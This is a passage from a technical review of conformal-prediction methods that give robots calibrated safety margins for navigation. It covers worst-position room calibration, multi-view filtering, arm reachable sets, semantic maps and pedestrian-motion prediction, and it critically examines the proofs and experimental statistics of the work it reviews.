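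Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. The margin changes the map, which changes the route, which changes the errors. The errors in deployment therefore no longer come from the distribution the engineer measured, even if the new room is drawn from the same distribution as the rooms used for the measurements. They compare this to a problem in imitation learning, where a program trained on an expert's driving makes a small mistake and ends up in situations the expert never met.

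Averaging over positions does not solve it. Suppose every room has 20 positions, and from exactly one of them the detector misses part of a chair. A view from a randomly chosen position is then correct with a probability of 95%. But if the planner's route includes the bad position in every room, the robot gets a wrong map in every run. The deduction needs

P(the region is correct from every position) ≥ 1 − ε,

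while calibration on randomly chosen views gives only

P(the region is correct from a random position) ≥ 1 − ε.

One response is to calibrate again. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, run the robot with the new margin, collect the errors that occur, compute the next margin from them, and repeat until the margin settles. They designed this for robots among other moving agents, whose reactions an engineer cannot list in advance. In a room that contains only furniture, an engineer can check the positions themselves.

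### Scoring a room by its worst position

In each calibration room, Dixit and colleagues run the detector from every state in a fixed set S, whether or not a planner would go there. The score of room i is

Uᵢ = the smallest q such that Aᵢ ⊆ Bᵢ,ₛ(q) for every s in S,

where Aᵢ is the space that the obstacles really occupy and Bᵢ,ₛ(q) is the union of the boxes detected from s, each enlarged by q on every side. In other words, it is the largest margin that any of the views needs. The room in the example scores 0.70 metres, whichever route the robot takes.

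Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025), who extended the work under the same title, keep the 15 most probable boxes in every view, however low their confidence. This way there is always a box to enlarge, so the score is always finite.

With 400 rooms and ε = 0.15, the calibrated margin was 0.75 metres. Calibrating on the errors averaged over rooms and positions gave a margin of 0.05 metres, so most of the 0.75 metres is needed to cover the worst positions. In return, the guarantee does not depend on the planner, so engineers can change the planner's settings without calibrating again.

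The guarantee does depend on S, though. No one can test every position in a room, so Dixit and colleagues use the sampled states from which their planner builds its paths. The extended version gives the number of samples as 400 in the main text and 2,000 in the appendix. If every sample had a different position, neighbouring samples in the 8-by-8-metre room would be about 40 centimetres apart with 400 samples and 18 centimetres apart with 2,000. The robot updates its map at regular intervals and may be between two samples when it does. A detector's output can change abruptly over a short distance, for example when the box around a chair drops from 15th to 16th place. The guarantee therefore holds exactly only if the robot takes its views at the sampled positions. Otherwise, we must also assume that the detector does no worse between the samples than at them.

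Mei and colleagues varied the number of sampled positions and got margins of 0.71 metres with 1,050, 0.69 with 1,500 and 0.75 with 2,000. Adding positions to a set can never lower its largest error, so the drop from 0.71 to 0.69 suggests that they drew new samples each time or used different rooms. The margin does not seem to be very sensitive to the number of samples in this range, but this does not bound the error at positions between the sampled ones.

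The sampled states also include only position and velocity, not the camera's direction, so the argument holds only if that direction is fixed or follows from the other values. For faster runs, Mei and colleagues kept the sampled positions and scaled up the speeds so that the old calibration would still apply. This works if the depth image depends on the camera's position and not on its speed.

### Checking the two proofs

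*Perceive With Confidence* derives its safety guarantee from two propositions, one about the detector and one about the robot.

Proposition 1 is about the detector. Unless the calibration set was among the unluckiest 1%, the enlarged boxes in a new room cover the obstacles from every state in S with probability at least 1 − ε. Let q̂ be the calibrated margin and U the score of the new room. The proof shows that three descriptions refer to the same event:

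- U ≤ q̂
- A ⊆ Bₛ(q̂) for every s in S
- the detector, with its boxes enlarged, makes no misdetection from any state in S

The calibration-conditional form of the rank argument gives the probability of the first, and so of all three. The proof assumes that the region grows with q. Boxes meet this condition because if a margin of 0.60 metres covers a chair, so does one of 0.75. The proof also works for any other map whose region only grows as a single setting increases. Mei and colleagues use this to calibrate a network that predicts the distance from each point to the nearest surface. The proof is correct for a finite S.

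Proposition 2 combines this detector with any safe planner and concludes that the probability of a collision is at most ε. Its proof contains a slip. Equation 7 of the extended version defines a misdetection that matters for safety, with F as the predicted free space:

cost = 1 if A ⊆ F, and 0 otherwise.

This counts an error only when the free space contains the obstacles completely. If the map marks half of a chair as free, the cost is 0, but the robot can drive into that half. A bound on this cost does not bound the risk of collision. The condition should be that the two sets overlap at all:

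cost = 1 if A ∩ F ≠ ∅, and 0 otherwise.

The 2024 version has the same formula, and its text also refers to containment. In the extended version, the sentence before the formula correctly states that free space and obstacles must not intersect, so Mei and colleagues evidently meant this stronger condition.

The conclusion still holds with the corrected cost. Proposition 1 gives A ⊆ B, and the map never marks any part of B as free, so A and F do not overlap. The corrected cost is therefore 0 whenever coverage holds. The experiments were not affected either, because the team counted any overlap between free space and an obstacle as a misdetection.

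Proposition 2 also omits the 1% risk of an unlucky calibration set, although this risk appears in the proof. For ε = 0.15, the full statement is that at most 15% of new rooms lead to a collision, with 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration set. The phrase "any safe planner" includes the remaining assumptions, such as static obstacles and a known position.

### Combining several views

With a margin of 0.75 metres, even a perfectly detected chair 0.60 metres wide blocks 2.10 metres of floor. A robot that relied on a single view would rarely find a way through a furnished room. Dixit and colleagues recover some of the space with a nondeterministic filter, which LaValle (2006) describes in *Nondeterministic Information Spaces*, a section of the textbook *Planning Algorithms*. Each observation leaves a set of possibilities. If every set contains the truth, so does their intersection,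 which is usually smaller. LaValle tracks a system that moves, so he enlarges the set after every action before intersecting it with the next observation. Stationary obstacles do not need this enlargement.

In the following example, a chair stands against a wall and occupies the stretch from 1.20 to 1.80 metres. The robot sees it from three positions.

| View | Detected box (m) | Box with margin (m) | Still marked as occupied (m) |
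|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00–1.60 | 0.25–2.35 | 0.25–2.35 |
| 2 | 1.30–2.00 | 0.55–2.75 | 0.55–2.35 |
| 3 | 2.10–2.60 | 1.35–3.35 | 1.35–2.35 |

After two views, the blocked stretch has shrunk from 2.10 to 1.80 metres and still contains the whole chair. The third view is off by 0.90 metres, more than the margin allows. Its region misses the chair's left 15 centimetres, so the intersection leaves them out and the map marks them as free. No later view can restore them, not even a perfect one from close up, because an intersection can only remove space.

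The filter frees space only where the boxes from different views differ. If the detector drew the same box every time, the blocked stretch would stay 2.10 metres wide. The gain should be greatest for false detections, since a box around empty floor disappears from the map unless later boxes cover the same place.

This argument holds if every view is correct, but a guarantee for single frames does not ensure that. If each view had an independent 5% chance of missing the edge of the chair, the map would have a 51% chance of losing it after 14 views, and would become less reliable the longer the robot looked. Proposition 1 avoids this problem because it covers all the sampled positions together. In at least 85% of rooms, no view removes any part of a real obstacle, however many views the robot takes. In the other rooms, the filter can make a momentary error permanent. Maps that weigh the evidence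 for and against each patch of floor can recover from a bad view, but the simple argument from coverage to safety does not apply to them.

An error in the robot's position estimate has the same effect as a detector error. If the estimate drifts by 30 centimetres between two views, the new boxes are 30 centimetres from where they should be, which uses up 30 of the 75 centimetres of margin. The proofs assume the position is known, so the margin includes no allowance for drift.

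### What the camera cannot see

The camera captures only part of the room from any one position. If every view also had to account for obstacles behind the robot, the margins would be enormous. Dixit and colleagues therefore count errors at each position only for obstacles visible from there. Proposition 1 then guarantees that, at every sampled position, the enlarged boxes contain every visible obstacle. The robot must treat the rest of the room as unknown space and may not enter it.

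This restriction affects the filter. In both versions, the update is the intersection of the old occupied region with the newly predicted one. Taken literally, with unknown space kept separate, this update would drop a chair that comes into view only when the robot rounds a corner, because the chair lies inside the new boxes but not in the old region, and the robot could then hit it. The update is sound if each region also includes everything the camera could not see from that position, since an obstacle might be there. LaValle's filter meets this condition because his sets contain every possibility that an observation leaves open. In terms of free space, the update means that a patch of floor becomes free once a view shows it in plain sight and outside all the enlarged boxes, and it then stays free.

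The software calculates which parts of the floor are hidden behind the occupied region. If that region contains the whole visible obstacle, the calculated hidden area is at least as large as the real one, so overestimating the obstacle's size only makes the robot more cautious.

The robot still makes progress, because each step reveals more of the room. If the goal is not yet in free space, the planner heads for a point on the boundary of the free space, chosen by how hard it is to reach and how far it is from the goal. The camera cannot see anything closer than one metre, so when the robot passes close to a chair, it relies entirely on earlier views. Any part of the chair that the filter has wrongly erased is most dangerous then. The robot also cannot see the floor around its own feet before its first step, so someone has to declare the starting area free.

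### States from which the robot cannot stop

A robot that is in free space now may be moving too fast to stay there. *Inevitable collision states*, by Fraichard and Asama (2004), introduced the concept of an inevitable collision state, in which the robot will eventually hit an obstacle whatever it does next. LaValle's example in *The region of inevitable collision* is a vehicle that is two metres from a wall and heading towards it at 100 kilometres per hour, so it is still in free space but certain to collide.

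A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared travels v²/2 metres before stopping, where v is its initial speed in metres per second. It stops in 8 centimetres from 0.4 metres per second, the average speed in the slower tests by Mei and colleagues. From their higher speed of 1.5 metres per second, it takes 1.13 metres, 14 times as far.

Unknown space makes the condition stricter, because a safe planner has to assume that all of it could be solid. Janson and colleagues therefore require that the robot never enter a state from which it could not avoid running into unseen space. A robot whose stopping distance exceeds its sensor range breaks this rule even in an empty hall, because it cannot rule out a wall just beyond its view. With a sensor range of five metres and the same brakes, a robot can travel at no more than about 3.2 metres per second.

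It is hard to establish whether a planner meets this condition. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state belongs to the region of inevitable collision. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations either are overly cautious or do not properly guarantee safety. Among static obstacles, a planner can ensure safety by accepting a motion only if the robot could end it by braking to a halt within known free space. This rules out some safe states, such as those from which the robot could avoid a collision by swerving but not by braking. It never admits a dangerous state, because a stopped robot cannot hit a stationary obstacle.

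### Calibrating the robot's own arm

For a robot arm, the obstacles may be easier to locate than the arm's own path. Kwon, Michaux and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres*, assume that the robot knows exactly where the obstacles are, and calibrate the space that the arm sweeps through as it moves. A neural network predicts this space. For each joint and each short interval of a motion, it outputs the centre ĉ and radius r̂ of a sphere meant to contain the joint. With c and r for the true sphere, the score is

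s = max(‖c − ĉ‖ + r − r̂, 0),

which is the amount by which the predicted radius has to grow for the sphere to contain the true one. Each joint gets its own margin. The planner encloses the link between two joints in a shape that contains both enlarged spheres and the space between them, and it accepts a motion only if none of these shapes touches an obstacle.

At a failure rate of 0.1% per joint, the margins ranged from 0.05 centimetres near the base to 0.75 centimetres at the far end of a seven-joint arm, about a hundredth of the margin for the chairs. The network has two advantages over a detector used on unfamiliar furniture. It only has to imitate a geometric calculation, and a computer can generate as many exact labels as needed, in this case 100,000 for calibration.

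The guarantee for an arm with n joints is

P(no collision during one interval) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹,

which for seven joints and ε = 0.001 is 0.999⁸, or 99.2%. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the errors at different joints are independent. Kwon and colleagues do not state this assumption, and it is doubtful, because one network predicts all the spheres for the same motion. At such a low failure rate the assumption hardly matters, since the union bound gives 1 − 8 × 0.001, which is also 99.2%.

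The more serious gap is that the theorem covers only one interval, while a motion consists of many. In the tests, the planner could plan up to 150 times per task. Even if each plan contained only one interval, the failure rates could add up to 120%, which would give no useful bound on the risk for the whole task. Scoring each task by its largest error would close this gap, as it does for rooms.

The planner also influences which errors occur. The calibration motions are drawn independently at random, but the planner searches for a motion that approaches the goal and clears the obstacles. This search tends to select motions for which the network predicts spheres that are too small, because these motions appear to clear obstacles that the arm would touch. The calibration does not account for this effect, which is a form of closed-loop shift. Scoring each starting state by its worst motion would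 account for it, but would make the margins larger.

In simulation, the arm hit nothing in 300 scenes with 10 to 40 boxes or in 14 household scenes, though with 40 boxes it reached its goal in only 37 of 100 scenes. SPARROWS, the exact calculation that the network imitates, succeeded in 40 of those 100 and took 0.24 seconds per plan instead of 0.21. The network is therefore slightly faster, but it lacks SPARROWS's proof of safety, which allows no failure rate. An arm that has to detect its obstacles would also need a calibrated detector. With both calibrations, the bound on its probability of a collision would be the sum of the two failure rates.

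## What happened when the method was tested?

The collision bound depends on assumptions that no real robot meets exactly. Mei and colleagues tested the calibrated box detector first in simulated rooms, where most of them hold by construction, and then on a real four-legged robot, where several do not.

### Simulated rooms with one to five chairs

Each simulated room measured 8 by 8 metres and held one to five randomly placed chairs, drawn from a large collection of designers' furniture models. To succeed, the robot had to walk to within one metre of a goal about seven metres away in less than 140 seconds. A whole run counted as a misdetection if one occurred at any point.

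The detector was 3DETR, a pre-trained network that draws boxes around objects in depth data. The worst-position margin, calculated from 400 calibration rooms at ε = 0.15, was 0.75 metres. The margin calculated from averaged errors was 0.05 metres. The team compared the results of using each margin and of using none.

In 100 new rooms from the same distribution, the robot with the 0.75-metre margin never collided. The exact 95% interval for its collision probability is 0 to 3.6%. Such an interval contains every probability that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low as the one observed and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high. This test comes closer to the conditions of the proof than any other test on this robot, and the result is far below the 15% limit.

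Misdetections test the method more directly than collisions do, because the calibration controls only misdetections. Mei and colleagues repeated the simulation for several values of ε. The share of runs with a misdetection was always below ε with the worst-position margin and always above it with the averaged margin. At ε = 0.15, the averaged margin led to a misdetection in 54 of 100 runs. For the worst-position margin, one table lists no misdetections and two others list seven, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even with seven in 100, the uncertainty interval for the misdetection rate is 3 to 14%, just below the 15% limit.

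Collision rates differed less clearly between the two margins. Across the values of ε, the robot avoided collisions in 95% to 99% of runs with the averaged margin and in 99% or 100% with the worst-position margin. The worst-position margin had one collision at one value of ε, so the abstract's claim that the method "consistently achieves 100% safety" is slightly too strong. Because a few chairs in 64 square metres leave plenty of room to pass an undetected chair leg without touching it, the team ran another test with a single chair on the straight line from start to goal. In that test, collisions exceeded the 15% limit both with the averaged margin and with no margin.

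### Changing the planner and the training data

The worst-position margin is supposed to work whatever the planner does. Mei and colleagues tested this by changing how heavily the planner weighs the remaining distance to the goal against the cost of the path so far.

| Margin | Weight on remaining distance | Collisions | Misdetections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 1 | 14% | 54% |
| Averaged | 10 | 2% | 64% |
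| Worst position | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | 10 | 0% | 2% |

The averaged margin's collision rate fell from 14% to 2%, and the rise in misdetections is small enough to be chance, so the table does not support the paper's claim that closed-loop shift makes the averaged margin less safe. It does support the more modest point that an engineer could not have predicted the collision rate from the calibration, since a planner setting unrelated to the detector changed that rate sevenfold. The 14% is also hard to reconcile with the comparison across values of ε, where the averaged margin led to a collision in only 1% of runs at ε = 0.15.

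Another rival method enlarged each box in proportion to one minus the detector's confidence. With this method, the robot reached the goal in 97% of runs, compared with 90% for the worst-position margin, and collided in only 3%. However, the method marked part of an obstacle as free in 67% of runs, so its collision rate alone is not enough to judge it by.

The robot reached its goal more often when the planner had more sampled positions to choose from, even though the margin hardly changed. It arrived in 47% of runs with 1,050 positions, 57% with 1,500, and 90% with 2,000. Mei and colleagues suspect that the planner has trouble finding feasible paths with fewer positions.

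Extra training reduces the margin if enough rooms remain for calibration. The team trained the detector further with an objective that puts the most weight on uncovered parts of obstacles. Training on 100 additional rooms lowered the margin from 0.75 to 0.65 metres. They also tried dividing a fixed stock of 400 rooms between training and calibration:

| Rooms for training | Rooms for calibration | Margin | Goal reached |
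|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% |

The last row shows the drawback of a small calibration set. To be 99% sure of 85% coverage, an engineer with 400 rooms can use the 357th smallest score, which leaves out the worst 11%, but an engineer with 100 rooms must use the 94th, which leaves out only the worst 6%. The better-trained detector did not make up for this difference.

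### Real rooms at two speeds

For the hardware tests, Mei and colleagues used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that carried a depth camera and did all its computing on board. They set up 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs in an 8-by-8-metre room, using eight chair models that were new to the detector. Some arrangements hid the goal or other chairs from view, and some left only narrow passages. The robot walked at about 0.4 metres per second and had 60 seconds to reach the goal. It attempted each arrangement twice, once with the worst-position method's margin of 0.73 metres and once with the averaged method's margin of 0.02 metres. Both margins came from simulation, and the paper does not explain why they differ slightly from the earlier 0.75 and 0.05.

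The robot avoided collisions in 27 of 30 runs with the larger margin, but hit a chair in half of the runs with the averaged margin. Dixit and colleagues describe the difference as a safety improvement of up to 40%, meaning percentage points.

The team then raised the speed to about 1.5 metres per second, which cut the typical time for a run from 28 seconds to 8. These tests used three of the eight models and 15 new arrangements of six chairs. The team also increased the radius of the goal area from 1 metre to 1.5.

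| Speed | Margin | Runs with a collision | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | Worst position | 3 of 30 (10%) | 2–27% |
| 0.4 m/s | Averaged | 15 of 30 (50%) | 31–69% |
| 1.5 m/s | Worst position | 3 of 15 (20%) | 4–48% |
| 1.5 m/s | Averaged | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 38–88% |

The thirty slower runs are too few to establish Mei and colleagues' conclusion that their confidence bound holds on hardware. A robot with a true collision risk of 15% would have three or fewer collisions in about a third of such series, and the result is also compatible with a true risk of 25%. If the collision rate stayed at 10%, it would take about 200 runs to bring the upper end of the confidence interval below 15%.

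The faster result, a 20% collision rate, neither confirms nor refutes the 15% limit. If the true risk were 15%, three or more collisions in 15 runs would still happen about 40% of the time.

The collision counts are evidence that the larger margin is safer than the averaged one. If both were equally safe, a difference as large as 3 against 15 collisions would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time, and one as large as the 3 against 10 in the faster runs about 3% of the time (treating all runs as independent). There is no such evidence of a difference in arrivals. In the faster runs, the robot reached the goal in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%) with the larger margin and 5 of 15 (33.3%) with the averaged one, a difference that chance would often produce. All ten runs that failed to arrive with the averaged margin ended in collisions. With the larger margin, seven runs failed to arrive but there were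 only three collisions, so in at least four runs the robot neither hit a chair nor arrived in time.

### Why the guarantee did not formally apply to the real rooms

Even several thousand real runs would not have tested the theorem, because the real rooms were not exchangeable with the calibration rooms. The simulation had one to five chairs per room and the laboratory had four to eight. A room's score is its largest error, and more chairs give more chances for a large one. The team also designed the laboratory arrangements to include hard cases, whereas the simulation placed chairs at random. They chose depth images because these differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do, but this does not show that the detector's errors had the same distribution in both. The 27 safe runs are therefore evidence that the margin carries over reasonably well to harder rooms, which the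 proof does not guarantee.

The detector may not have caused at least one of the three collisions at the slower speed. Mei and colleagues report that the averaged margin led to misdetections in every run and that the larger margin reduced them by 93.3%. That leaves two runs out of 30 with a misdetection, but three with a collision. If these figures are right, the robot hit a chair in a run where its map never marked any part of a chair as free, so some other premise must have failed. For example, the robot's estimate of its own position may have drifted, or it may have strayed too far from the planned path. Mei and colleagues do not discuss the cause. The same comparison isn't possible for the faster runs, because the team did not record the chairs' true positions, which slowed the system down.

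### Lost floor space and a network that follows the obstacle's shape

The narrow passages in the real rooms were about 1.8 metres wide. A margin of 0.73 metres on each side took up more than three quarters of that width and left the robot about 0.34 metres. Combining several views can recover some of the lost space.

Boxes waste more space when the furniture stands at an angle, because the sides of the boxes stay parallel to the walls. A square chair 0.60 metres wide, turned by 45 degrees, needs a box 0.85 metres wide with empty corners. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated in simulated rooms with randomly rotated chairs and more sampled positions, the margin rose to 1.10 metres. At that margin, any gap up to 2.20 metres wide, such as a 1.8-metre passage, looks blocked from a single view.

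They therefore tried NU-MCC, a network that takes a colour and depth image and predicts distances to the nearest surface instead of boxes. They calibrated its distance threshold on 300 rooms with 812 sampled positions. The region to avoid then roughly follows the chair's outline and has no empty corners. In one test room, the robot using boxes got stuck between oversized obstacles, the robot using the uncalibrated network hit a chair, and the robot using the calibrated network arrived safely.

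In 100 new rooms with rotated chairs, the calibrated network reached the goal much more often than the calibrated boxes and took shorter paths, with no loss of safety. The size of the gain in success rate is unclear because Mei and colleagues give it as 46% in the abstract and introduction but 40% in the results. The difference can't be explained by one figure being in percentage points and the other relative to the boxes' success rate, because the network would then have succeeded in more than 100% of runs. In their hardware comparisons, such percentages are percentage points. If the same is true here, the gain is at least 40 points, far more than chance could produce in 100 rooms.

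The calibrated network has been tested only in simulation. It needs colour as well as depth, so its errors may change more than the box detector's when moving from simulation to a real room.

### A planner that keeps its distance from people and cars

Mei and colleagues treat all obstacles alike, but a robot outdoors may need to give a person more room than a tree. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrated a map that gives each cell of ground a probability for each of five labels: person, car, truck, tree and free. The robot had to reach a goal while staying at least 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and 0.5 from trees.

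Each cell gets a label set, as in the four-cell example. The score of a calibration environment comes from its worst measured cell over all moments and a set of routes. The planner then assumes whichever label in the set requires the robot to stay farthest away. If a cell is probably a tree but its set also includes "person", the robot stays 4 metres away. If this leaves no route to the goal, the robot explores until further views shrink the sets.

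The tests used a wheeled robot in 70-by-25-metre areas in Gazebo, a robot simulator. Each area contained one person, one car and one truck in random positions, and nine trees in fixed rows. The person tended to stand near the trees and was often partly hidden.

The test used 50 calibration environments and allowed a 10% risk that an unlucky calibration set would make the method fall short of its 95% target. Fifty environments are barely enough to meet these requirements. The threshold has to be the largest of the 50 scores, because using the second largest would raise the risk to 28%.

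Sundarsingh and colleagues compared their planner with two others. One also used label sets but relied on the map's probabilities without correcting them, adding labels from the most likely down until their total probability reached the target. The other used only the most likely label.

| Planner | Promised success | True label always in the set | Mission success | Mean path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
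| Conformal sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 85% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 62.5 m |
| Most likely label | none | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

Most failures of the two rival planners happened because the map labelled a half-hidden person as a tree, and the robot came too close before it recognised the person.

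The conformal planner's mission results correspond to one, two and three failures in 61 test environments. The exact intervals for its success rate start at 91%, 89% and 86%, so only the 85% promise is confirmed with any confidence. The coverage of 93.4%, against a target of 95%, is well within chance. The planner's advantage over uncalibrated sets in completed missions is clear at the lower targets, but at 95% it could also be chance (one failure against about four). The extra caution made paths longer. At the 95% target, the average path was about 50% longer than with the most likely label.

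In theory, the guarantee requires the score to cover every route the robot could take. Checking a list of positions is not enough, because a cell's probabilities depend on all the earlier views of it. The number of possible routes is infinite, and Sundarsingh and colleagues used ten random ones per environment, which leaves a gap in the guarantee. When they tried 1, 5 and 20 routes instead, with a target of 90%, coverage was between 88% and 90%. This suggests that the number of routes matters little in these environments.

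Another test ran the 90% planner at dusk and dawn with one to ten randomly placed trees, without recalibration. Coverage fell to 80.3% and mission success to 93.4%, and the trees seemed to matter more than the light. A demonstration on a real wheeled robot produced path lengths but no success rates. One of its settings was meant to guarantee 99% coverage, which would require at least 99 calibration environments instead of the 50 used.

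### Two definitions of success

This planner's 98% mission completion rate and the four-legged robot's 90% safe-run rate measure different things. Mei and colleagues count a run as safe if the robot hits nothing, so a robot that gets stuck still counts as safe. They report arrivals separately and don't guarantee them. For Sundarsingh and colleagues, a mission succeeds only if the robot arrives and keeps every required distance, so passing 3.5 metres from a person counts as a failure. This standard is harder to meet, but failing it is often less serious than a collision.

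If the four-legged robot, too, had to reach its destination for a run to count as a success, its success rate would drop from 80% to 53% in the faster runs and from 100% to about 90% in the main simulation.

Sundarsingh and colleagues use the calibration to guarantee that the robot will keep its distance from obstacles. To guarantee that it will also arrive, they assume that exploration always shrinks the sets enough for a route to appear. A robot facing a person who might be behind any of several trees could explore for a long time without meeting that condition.

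The two methods also differ in unseen space, which the planner of Mei and colleagues may not enter. Sundarsingh and colleagues count a cell as free if the sensor has never returned a measurement from it. They assume that the sensor looks in all directions and gets a reading from every object within range. Their simulated camera covered only 90 degrees, but they saw no failures from this. Their calibration score measures wrong labels only on objects that the sensor has registered. If an object returns no measurement, as might happen with a pane of glass, the score leaves it out, and the robot can drive into it even when every label set on the map is correct.

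## Does the guarantee hold for obstacles that move and react?

Binny and Dixit note that the guarantee of Mei and colleagues covers only static environments. A pedestrian will have moved by the time the robot arrives, so the planner needs a region to avoid for each future moment. These regions must cover errors in both detection and predicted motion. Most research so far calibrates the prediction and treats the obstacles' current positions as known.

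Braking also no longer reliably prevents collisions, because a person can walk into a stopped robot. The planner therefore cannot ensure in advance that a collision-free plan will always exist, and the guarantees below hold only while it finds one.

### A region for each future moment

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, combined conformal regions with model predictive control. A model predictive controller plans a few seconds ahead, carries out only the first step of the plan, and then plans again from new measurements. For each future time t, a predictor such as a neural network estimates the person's position ŷₜ. The score is the distance between this estimate and the true position yₜ, and its calibrated value qₜ is the radius of a circle around ŷₜ. The planner requires

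‖xₜ − ŷₜ‖ ≥ b + qₜ for t = 1, …, T,

where xₜ is the robot's planned position and b is the distance at which robot and person would touch. If the person is within qₜ of the predicted position, the true distance is at least b.

The method calibrates each of the T moments at ε/T and applies the union bound to cover them all together. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues tested it on a simulated mobile robot and a simulated self-driving vehicle, and said the union bound might make the method too cautious. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls this use of the union bound naive and adopts a tighter approach by Cleaveland and colleagues, which calibrates whole trajectories.

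As with rooms, the remedy is to give each recorded scene one score, its largest error. Predictions get worse the further ahead they look, so each error is first divided by σₜ, the error one would expect at that horizon:

s = max ‖yⱼ,ₜ − ŷⱼ,ₜ‖ / σₜ over all people j and times t.

The radius at time t is qσₜ, where q is the calibrated score. The values of σₜ must come from data outside the calibration set. The calibration scenes also need about as many people as the robot will meet, because a larger crowd has more chances of producing a large error. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) uses this kind of score for the vehicle's own predicted motion, taking the largest normalised error over all horizons and pose coordinates.

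### One pedestrian over three seconds

Suppose a model predicts that a pedestrian will keep walking straight ahead. An engineer has 29 recorded walks, chooses ε = 0.10, and knows from other data that the typical errors after one, two and three seconds are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 metres. In one recorded walk, the errors were 0.12, 0.40 and 0.60 metres. Dividing these by the typical errors gives 1.2, 1.6 and 1.2, and the walk's score is the largest of these, 1.6. The rank is 30 × 0.90 = 27. If the 27th smallest score is 2.0, the radii are twice the typical errors.

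| Seconds ahead | Predicted position | Radius, union bound | Radius, largest error | Radius, largest normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 0.28 m | 0.95 m | 0.20 m |
| 2 | 2.0 m | 0.66 m | 0.95 m | 0.50 m |
| 3 | 3.0 m | 1.30 m | 0.95 m | 1.00 m |

The union bound calibrates each moment at a failure rate of 3.3%. With 29 walks, the radius at each moment is therefore the largest error seen at that moment, and with 28 walks it would be infinite. Using the largest error across all moments without normalising gives a single radius. The errors at three seconds determine that radius, so it is far too large at one second.

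If the robot and the pedestrian each have a radius of 0.30 metres, they touch when their centres are 0.60 metres apart. With the normalised radii, the robot's centre must be at least 0.80, 1.10 and 1.60 metres from the three predicted positions. Suppose the pedestrian slows down and veers off, and after three seconds is 2.4 metres along the corridor and 0.7 metres to the side. That is 0.92 metres from the predicted position, so their centres are still at least 0.68 metres apart. Without the normalised radii, the planner could have sent the robot to a point 2.7 metres along and 0.6 metres to the side, which is 0.67 metres from the predicted position but only 0.32 metres from the real one, so the two would collide.

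These radii cover only one plan, but a controller that replans ten times a second makes 300 plans in half a minute. Binny and Dixit therefore take the largest prediction error over the whole run for each number of steps ahead. The robot carries out only the first step of each plan, so it avoids collisions at the planned moments if the one-step regions contain the obstacles throughout the run and the planner always finds a plan. The regions for later steps make the robot start its detour early enough for a plan to exist.

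### Safe-Ballbot

*Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) used the method, with a separate radius for each moment, on a simulated robot that balances on a ball. Such a robot has to lean before it can accelerate, so it cannot dodge quickly. From its top speed of 0.5 metres per second, it needs almost two seconds to stop at its planned acceleration limit of 0.26 metres per second squared.

Every 0.1 seconds, the software fits a constant velocity to each obstacle's last five observed positions and extends the motion 2.5 seconds ahead in 25 steps. The planner represents obstacles as ellipses (discs in the tests with predicted motion) and lengthens their half-axes by the conformal radius for each step. Vu and Nguyen calibrated the radii at ε = 0.10 on 200 simulated trajectories, with 20 predictions from each. The radius grows from 1.7 centimetres at the start to 18 centimetres after one second and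 61 centimetres after 2.5 seconds. On new trajectories, each step's region contained the obstacle in 89% to 91% of cases, close to the intended 90%.

In 30 random scenarios with two obstacles that turned and changed speed unpredictably, the robot collided in seven runs without the enlargement and in none with it. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The median smallest clearance per run was 28 centimetres, compared with 13 for a planner that knew the obstacles' future paths, so the robot made wider detours than necessary. In a single 90-second run among three obstacles, the enlargement reduced collisions from three to one.

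Vu and Nguyen attribute the remaining collision to the limits of the guarantee, which applies to one step and one obstacle at a time. Calibrating for all 25 steps with the union bound would require at least 249 independent examples, but the 4,000 predictions come from only 200 independent trajectories. Even with enough examples, this calibration would cover only one plan for one obstacle.

The safety argument also does not apply when the planner relaxes its distance constraints, which it did in about 5% of its updates in the 30 scenarios because it could not meet them. When an obstacle turned by 90 degrees within a second, the enlarged regions left the robot 0.8 centimetres of clearance. Faster or more sudden turns, which the calibration data did not contain, led to collisions with or without the enlargement.

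### The cost of many obstacles

The planning problem in Safe-Ballbot grows in proportion to the number of ellipses, so planning in dense crowds takes a lot of computation. Shin, Ra and Yang (2026), in *From Prediction Uncertainty to Conformalized Distance Fields for Safe Motion Planning*, use a distance field instead of a separate region for each obstacle. The field gives the distance from every location to the nearest obstacle. They predict this field and calibrate a lower bound on the whole of it. If the bound holds, any path that keeps enough distance according to it is safe.

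Calibrating a function over all locations would normally be harder than calibrating one number, but it is manageable here because the errors in the field turn out to be combinations of a few recurring shapes. A short list of coefficients can therefore describe them, and its length does not depend on the number of obstacles. Shin, Ra and Yang report that the computation needed for each planning step is "largely insensitive to obstacle count", in tests that included a quadrotor among up to 280 moving obstacles. However, this simple error structure is an observation, and a different kind of scene might not share it.

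An earlier method by the same group also replaced position errors with another measure. *Egocentric Conformal Prediction for Safe and Efficient Navigation in Dynamic Cluttered Environments* (Shin, Lee and Yang, 2025) counts only errors that bring an obstacle closer to the robot than predicted, so a pedestrian who walks away faster than expected doesn't increase the margin. In the 2026 tests, methods of this type and methods that calibrate each location separately became too cautious or too slow in some scenes where the new method reached the goal.

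### When people respond to the robot

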